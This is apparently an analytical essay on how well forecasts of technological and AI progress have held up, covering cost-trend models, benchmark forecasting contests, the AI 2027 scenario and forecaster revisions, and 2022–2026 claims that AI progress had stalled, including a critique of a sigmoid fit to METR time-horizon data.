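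A writer could just as easily list cases where forecasters expected too much. Early forecasts of human-level AI were often far too optimistic, and forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Neither this list nor a list of cases where forecasters expected too little shows which error is more common.

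### The costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond applied one forecasting rule to 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals, rather than relying on famous cases. For each technology, they forecast costs after a past date using only costs from before it, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, looking up to 20 years ahead.

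Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + noise

In this model, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and assumes it will keep changing at its recent average rate. A setback has a permanent effect, because the next forecast starts from the new level and does not return to the earlier trend line. Farmer and Lafond found this rule more accurate on average than fitting a straight line through all the data, especially over short periods.

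The error grows for two reasons. New shocks accumulate each year, and any mistake in the estimated rate is multiplied by the number of years ahead. For a forecast h years ahead that uses the last m yearly changes, the average squared error is roughly proportional to

h + h²/m

The table gives the typical error this implies, as a multiple of the noise in a single year:

| Years ahead | Using 5 yearly changes | Using 16 yearly changes |
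|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Actual errors grew in this way but were about 40% larger, because good and bad years tended to cluster. In principle, a bad year therefore makes another somewhat more likely, but allowing for this improved the forecasts by only a few per cent. Part of the clustering may come from the data, since many of the figures are yearly averages.

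Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If technologies often changed their rate of improvement, older data would have made the forecasts worse. The data contain several clear structural breaks, but these were not common or large enough to make past rates useless. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there were fewer data to test this.

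The results also show how common setbacks are while a trend continues. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with noise of about 15%. If the noise follows a bell curve, the cost doesn't fall in roughly one year in four. Transistor costs fell much faster relative to their noise, so they should go a year without falling only about once in 50 years. One bad year is therefore very little evidence of a break in the trend for solar panels, but would be a good reason to look for one in transistors.

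This sample has a selection problem too. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. A technology that improved at first and then became more expensive could be excluded, which would make trends look more persistent than they are. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with random halves of the 53 remaining technologies and got similar results, but this doesn't test the effect of leaving out the 13.

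### Which trends persist

Farmer and Lafond's model allows a rough estimate of how likely an improving technology's cost is to keep falling, though no study gives a single rate at which trends of every kind continue. If a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 16 years, with the noise typical of such technologies, there is about a 95% chance that it will be cheaper in ten years. There is a little over an 80% chance that its cost will fall at least half as fast as before. Both figures are probably somewhat too high because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies.

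Even when a trend persists, the range of possible outcomes can be wide. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the model's central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents. But its 95% range runs from about 2 cents to just over a dollar, with a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The estimate applies to costs, not to how fast people adopt a technology. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 solar panels produced only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar will fall far short of 20%. This extrapolation was far too optimistic, although the IEA's flat projections for solar were far too low.

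The estimate is also a poor guide to votes, epidemics or business sales, where growth often changes direction and forecasts are more accurate on average if they assume a trend will weaken. Record life expectancy has been steadier. It rose for well over a century at rates that varied by about a third, but in the 2010s the rise slowed to roughly half its early rate.

A forecaster should give less weight to past growth that came from a source that can run out, such as preventing child deaths or lowering voltage. A product's cost can fall through many different improvements, so the trend can continue after one of them runs out.

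## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Some of the first AI researchers expected human-level machines decades too soon, while most people who forecast benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022 underestimated them. More recent forecasts have had mixed results.

### Missed deadlines

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that around 1978 machines would begin designing better machines and set off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years he had pushed his date back by 16 years, so he reacted to slow progress, but not enough.

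Muehlhauser (2016), who collected these forecasts for Open Philanthropy, also describes the earliest known survey of experts. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two groups, nearly three in five of those surveyed, were too early.

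One of the most quoted failed predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered earlier failures. That caution may have contributed to later underestimates of AI progress, though nobody has tested this.

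### Benchmark contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reported the first results:

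| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had considered results this high on MATH and MMLU extremely unlikely. Progress was slower than they expected only on the altered images, which test how easy a system is to fool.

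Forecasters predicted that the top score on MATH would be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. That day, a system called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters hadn't expected scores above 50% until 2025, so they would still have underestimated how soon that would happen.

Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made the forecasts look worse. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without this limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

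Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecasts for MATH surprisingly high. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June, and he later compared them with those of other groups in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile, so neither was a surprise. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than he did.

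Hypermind's forecasters improved only on MATH. Their MMLU forecasts were again far too low, even though Steinhardt had warned them. Their median when he warned them was 72.5%, while he estimated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%. We cannot tell whether Metaculus had improved, because Steinhardt did not include its forecasts in his first-year comparison.

Steinhardt thought AI experts had done better in the second year partly because they made formal forecasts. His low opinion of experts in the first year had come from remarks in casual conversation, including his own. People who volunteer a public forecast may also know more than those who don't.

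The contest's rules also mattered. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, but the contest did not allow calculators. Two forecasters who disagree about such a rule can both be right about how fast AI is improving.

### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people predicted developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and others were experts in these fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had an answer by mid-2025.

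In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to this and three other AI results, as listed in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
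|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these four results were independent, getting all of them would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they all depended on the same improvements in language models, so the real ratio is much smaller. The experts still did better on each question, though they also underestimated progress.

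Domain experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, but there their optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' poor result on AI therefore doesn't show that they are bad forecasters in general, or that expecting rapid technological progress is always more accurate.

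Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to regularly collect forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of these forecasts are for far less progress than the leaders of AI companies expect. In the later *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Institute judged from recent benchmark results that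 the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a June report on the panel's eighth round. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the Institute's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It will take years to find out whether these dates are too late.

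The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report because one question had asked participants to predict how the panel would later judge events, according to a discussion of the Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. That prediction is different from a participant's own probability that something will happen.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were a self-selected group. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, compared their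 median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert solution = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
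| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Three of the starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Without o3, the FrontierMath score was only 2%, and some respondents answered before AI Digest had updated its figures. The RE-Bench result comes from one system on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks another system might have scored higher.

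Forecasts were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, some respondents did not extend the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that suggested their systems could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to climb quickly towards the maximum because companies put so much effort into that benchmark.

The error on revenue was larger. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and Epoch estimates that revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure. It actually grew about 4.8-fold, which surprised even people who expected AI to advance very quickly.

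Respondents also underestimated one kind of danger. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025, and the survey's organisers judged that it did. But respondents expected much more public concern about technology than there was. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

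Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, made ten more predictions in January 2026. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she scored the predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. AI had achieved, or probably achieved, three of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Of the harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was arguably within reach, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

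Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed by August is weaker evidence of this, because if her probabilities were right, we would expect about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the total could easily end up there. She also asked two AI systems to help with the scoring, and several verdicts were matters of judgement.

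### AI 2027

In April 2025 a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build machines far more intelligent than people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had written a scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander calls that scenario remarkably accurate in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, though he helped write *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge. Some of the 2021 scenario's errors made progress look too slow. For example, it had AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

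*AI 2027* is partly a forecast. Eli Lifland, another of its authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to choose the most likely course for the main developments, but then had to add details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, their final story about the AI systems' goals had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

The most likely year for an event can also be earlier than the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. A project that could finish in two years might also take 30, and the chance of a long delay makes the median later. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

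The authors judged in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August the AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the August comparison dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The authors also chose which measures to include and how to combine them.

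They acknowledged several misses. China had not combined its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and AI companies were less secure than it had described. Public concern about AI had hardly increased on the survey question they had chosen. The chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was much closer to what happened. Overall, the scenario had the direction of events roughly right but predicted them too early.

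Other optimistic forecasts will soon be tested. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It also notes that Anthropic has not made clear how likely it thinks this is, since some of its statements suggest more than 50% and others are more cautious.

### Changes after disappointments and successes

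Most forecasting contests record only one prediction from each person, along with the outcome. Testing whether disappointments make forecasters too pessimistic requires a record of how the same people changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published one, which is unusual. The table lists their main changes since 2022, based on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and, for the last row, the April update.

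| Date | Forecaster | Change in median for AGI | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2060 to 2050 | He had badly underestimated MATH and MMLU |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2029 to 2027 | He had joined OpenAI that year |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2050 to 2038 | Probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4; he no longer remembers exactly |
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2038 to 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
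| December 2024 | Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | A new forecasting model and better RE-Bench scores than he expected |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | The gap between benchmarks and real work; slower gains from basic training |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Early dates from two versions of the *AI 2027* forecasting model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers |
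| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | A discussion with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | First results from a revised model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | 2030 to end of 2030 | None stated; in November he had said progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons; more useful programming systems |

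The two forecasters moved their forecasts later after some disappointments and earlier after successes, but some of the changes had other causes, such as a corrected calculation. The changes after bad news were fairly small. Neither forecaster said the trend had ended, and both still expected AGI within about ten years.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo revised a forecast after a single AI success. The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will reach the "automated coder" stage, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo had thought this would require AI that could complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he reduced this to one-year tasks. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimated, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

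We can't yet use the regression for forecast revisions to test whether Kokotajlo overreacted, because nobody can calculate the remaining error until AGI arrives. The direction of successive changes offers a weaker test. Including earlier figures, some of which the AI Futures Project inferred from other answers, his median moved earlier four times in a row, later four times in a row, and then earlier again. We would expect such runs from someone who adjusts too slowly, but they could easily be chance. If each change were equally likely to go either way, nine changes would reverse direction at most twice about one time in seven.

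Forecasters may also have moved their dates later without having made a mistake. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The median is the end of 2029. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, eight equally likely years remain, and the median moves to the end of 2030. The date is now a year later, though the only bad news is that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

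The later date doesn't mean that the first forecast was too early. That forecast gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, with an average date of the end of 2025 in those cases, and an 80% chance of arriving later, with an average date of the end of 2030. Weighted by their chances, these dates average to the end of 2029, the original forecast. The forecast moved later only because AGI didn't arrive on the early dates. Until AGI arrives, even a perfect forecaster may keep moving the date later.

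The passage of time explains only a small part of the changes in Kokotajlo's forecast, because his median moved about two and a half years later in the nine months to January 2026. The AI Futures Project also pointed out, in a reply to a reader, that computing power and the research workforce are expected to grow more slowly in later years, so a disappointment can add more years to a forecast than an equally large success would remove.

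Some news reports exaggerated how much forecasts changed after *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared the scenario's most likely year with a later median, or with the output of a model that used Lifland's assumptions. Those numbers would have differed even if nobody had changed their mind. The project's more recent dates also need careful interpretation. Since August 2026, it has explicitly assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government decision to slow AI would not make those dates wrong.

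Larger groups have mostly moved their dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report written mainly by language models and checked by researchers, reviews these changes. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between, so the change followed a success. Over a longer period, estimates on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five, but we can't tell from the start and end alone how users reacted to each disappointment. Rewording a survey question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

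### Persistent underestimation and reactions to setbacks

There is evidence that some groups of forecasters have persistently underestimated AI progress on some measures. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were far too low two years in a row, and the tournament's participants gave low probabilities to several AI results. The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmarks much more accurately but badly underestimated revenue. Looking only at benchmark scores from 2022 makes the bias seem stronger than it has been since.

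Hypermind's second miss on MMLU came after a year of unexpectedly fast progress, so it cannot have been a reaction to a setback. Its forecasters gave too little weight to good results, much as the International Energy Agency did with solar power. Before Minerva, the tournament's superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%. They learnt from Minerva's success and raised their forecasts considerably, but perhaps not enough, as their forecasts were still lower than the experts'.

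None of this evidence shows forecasters dismissing the trend after each setback. Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions come closest to a test, but the two expect much faster progress than most people and never declared the trend over. The expert panel could eventually provide better evidence. In June 2026 it repeated a question for the first time, one from its first round in the summer of 2025. If it also collects one-year forecasts of benchmark results before and after a disappointing model is released, researchers could learn within a year whether participants lowered their forecasts too far.

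## Reports that AI had stalled, 2022 to 2026

Public claims that AI had stalled usually came after a new system or set of test scores that some people found disappointing, whereas contests record what forecasters expected before a result. Four such claims drew wide attention: an essay by Gary Marcus in March 2022, news reports in November 2024, the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and a paper from the Wharton School in February 2026.

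We can check each claim against two series, METR's 50% time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Most systems have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each system together. Unlike a percentage score, the index has no built-in maximum, because harder benchmarks can extend the scale. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

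The time horizons below are METR's estimates, as given by the journalist Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The index values come from Epoch AI, and the GPT-3.5 value is for a June 2023 version of the model.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | 113 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
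| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |

Both series have risen further since. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and put it at 16 hours or more. It considers its tasks too short to measure beyond that. On the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September.

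### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made his claim in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, is the basis of every system in the table. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had found that language models improved in a regular way with more training data, a relationship called a scaling law. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns.

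He cited recent results. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had built models larger than GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, and found that size helped less with toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Researchers at Google had concluded that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. In a contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a program that used only explicit symbols and rules had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

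Marcus could also point to forecasts that had been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said the technique would obviously outperform radiologists within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 it had not replaced any radiologists.

Besides citing weak results, Marcus objected in the essay to using next-word prediction as the measure, because predicting the next word well is different from understanding a text. He also compared scaling laws with Moore's law, as regularities that might not last. He proposed combining deep learning with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary software.

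Less than four months later, Google's language model Minerva scored far higher on the MATH benchmark than earlier models had. GPT-4 came out a year after the essay, with a time horizon eight times as long as GPT-3.5's and an index score 13 points higher. If Marcus meant that larger networks had almost stopped getting better at reasoning, he was wrong, though he had hedged with "may" and "perhaps".

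Marcus says he meant something else by the essay, which he described in an interview with the computing magazine Communications of the ACM as an explanation of why scaling would not lead to AGI. A reader of his newsletter objected that GPT-4 had been a significant advance. In the same discussion, Marcus wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attacked him for saying that deep learning was not bringing AGI.

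The essay partly supports this reading, since Marcus also argued in it that deep learning was only a small part of what trustworthy AI would need. Nobody can settle that claim yet. But Marcus based his sentence about scaling limits on test results for particular models, so later results can count against it even if people don't agree on what AGI is.

### The reports of November 2024

The next claims were about pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The company can then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach the model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had released its first such reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

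On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI employees thought it was better at language but not reliably better at coding. Two days later Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, said gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of the companies' hopes.

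Most of this evidence came from anonymous employees, and outsiders could not test the models. Altman replied on X that there was no wall. Marcus took The Information's report as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns.

A company can gain less from each larger pretraining run and still build much better systems by another method. Reuters itself made this distinction, describing reasoning models as the new path companies were taking.

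OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Altman warned users not to expect record benchmark scores. The model scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, the best result for a model without reasoning training and almost nine points above GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. But it scored five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months before GPT-4.5. The best models without reasoning training had gained about 6 points a year, while the overall record has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out.

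The reports were therefore probably right that pretraining alone had become the slower way to improve a model. "Plateaued" was too strong if it meant no gain at all. The index cannot show how far the returns had fallen, because it doesn't adjust for the computing power used for each model.

Overall, AI progress was speeding up. According to Epoch AI, the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Nobody could have detected the change reliably by November 2024, but the record score on the index rose from 137 in September 2024 to 153 in November 2025. Readers who took the reports to mean that AI as a whole had stalled were badly wrong.

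Sutskever did not retract his claim. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. His claim was about which method would produce the next gains, so gains from reasoning training don't refute it.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate in any subject, but many users were disappointed. ChatGPT used a router to choose between a quick version of GPT-5 and a slower reasoning version. The router malfunctioned on the first day, which made the system look much less capable. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, which some users preferred, and brought it back for paying customers within days.

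A reader commenting on a forum post by tdko pointed out that the router ran only in ChatGPT. Programmers who connected to GPT-5 directly did not have that problem, so two people judging "GPT-5" on the same day could be using quite different systems.

Marcus called GPT-5 "overhyped and underwhelming". He acknowledged that it might be a moderate improvement, but listed errors like those of earlier systems and again concluded that scaling alone would not produce AGI. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. He suggested that companies had turned to refining models after pretraining because larger models had disappointed them, and he doubted that refinement would improve models as much as earlier increases in size had.

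On the index, however, GPT-5 kept up with the trend. It scored 2.5 points above the previous record of 147.5, held by OpenAI's o3-pro, which was two months older. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over those two months was 2.2 points. GPT-5's time horizon of three hours was more than four times that of o1, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

GPT-5 fell short of what people expected from its name. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4, nearly twice the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in the meantime, so regular users had already seen most of the improvement, and GPT-5 was only a small step up from o3.

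A single result on one measure can mislead in a similar way. According to tdko, METR gave the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a time horizon of 39 minutes, compared with 90 for the slightly older o3. The two models are about one point apart on the index.

The record score rose by another 12 points in the ten months after GPT-5, or about 15 points a year. Altman admitted that OpenAI had mishandled parts of the launch. The later scores resolve Newport's doubt about refinement, at least on benchmarks, but they don't resolve Marcus's claim about AGI.

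### The Wharton sigmoid

In the paper dated 9 February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They took the 15 systems that METR had marked as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are fitted parameters. METR had said that a sigmoid would put the inflection point far in the future, but this one put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

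At the inflection point, 6 June 2025, δ₁d + δ₂ is zero, so σ is one half and the curve puts the horizon at γ/2. Over time, σ approaches 1 and the horizon approaches γ, so the curve can never rise above twice its value on that date.

Ge and colleagues did not report γ, the ceiling of their sigmoid, but it can be roughly estimated. On METR's original task suite, o3 had a horizon of about 90 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had one of about 137 minutes in August. The sigmoid typically missed the data by about 5 minutes, so its value in early June was probably between those two horizons. That implies a ceiling between 3 and 4.6 hours.

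#### How the fit weighs old and new systems

The early date of the inflection point depends partly on how the fit counts errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR's exponential minimises the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve is 20% too high for three systems:

| Measured horizon | Error in minutes | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
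|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.033 |
| 40 minutes | 8 | 64 | 0.033 |
| 160 minutes | 32 | 1,024 | 0.033 |

The three errors count equally in logarithms, but in minutes the last system's error counts 1,600 times as much as the first's. A curve fitted in minutes can therefore miss the early systems by large percentages with almost no effect on its overall fit, as long as it passes close to the newest ones. Only three of the 15 systems, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, came out after 6 June 2025, and whether the curve has passed its inflection point depends heavily on them.

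Squared errors in minutes give the most weight to the longest horizons, which METR knows least precisely. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5 to 66 hours. Counting errors in minutes might still be reasonable for someone who cares about hours of work.

Ge and colleagues compared their sigmoid with several other curves. Converted into a typical error in minutes, by taking the square root of the mean squared error, their results are:

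| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 5 minutes |
| Two components, each a sigmoid | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two components, each a flexible curve | 23 minutes |
| Two components, each exponential | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has by far the smallest error, but it was the only curve designed to minimise that error. It also has three adjustable numbers, compared with two for METR's exponential, and all the errors are measured on data already used in the fits. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not consider the comparison fair. A sigmoid can also fit early exponential growth closely without showing where the ceiling is.

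#### Base models and reasoning

The two-component curve is the more interesting part of the paper, because it offers a cause for the slowdown:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning training, and "reasoning" is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. Because the two multiply, the total can look like one unbroken exponential if reasoning starts to rise steeply as base levels off.

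The fit puts the inflection point for base models on 21 November 2024, within two weeks of the reports about Orion, and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. By the second date, reasoning would have reached half its ceiling. Further progress in reasoning could then raise the bracketed part of the formula from 1 + γ₂/2 to at most 1 + γ₂, which would multiply the time horizon by less than two.

Ge and colleagues let the rest of the field judge whether another breakthrough as important as reasoning will come. Their date for reasoning is an extrapolation, since the newest system in the data predates it by more than six months, and only about half of the 15 systems use reasoning.

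#### The test against later systems

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, four days before the date on the paper. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, far above the sigmoid's ceiling of 3 to 4.6 hours. That estimate uses a newer version of the task suite than the ceiling does, and GPT-5's horizon is a third longer on the newer version, at about three hours. Raising the ceiling by a third gives roughly 4 to 6 hours, still no more than half the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

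Its lower bound of 5 hours falls inside that range, so this result alone does not quite rule out the ceiling. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a system fails as well as tasks it solves, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

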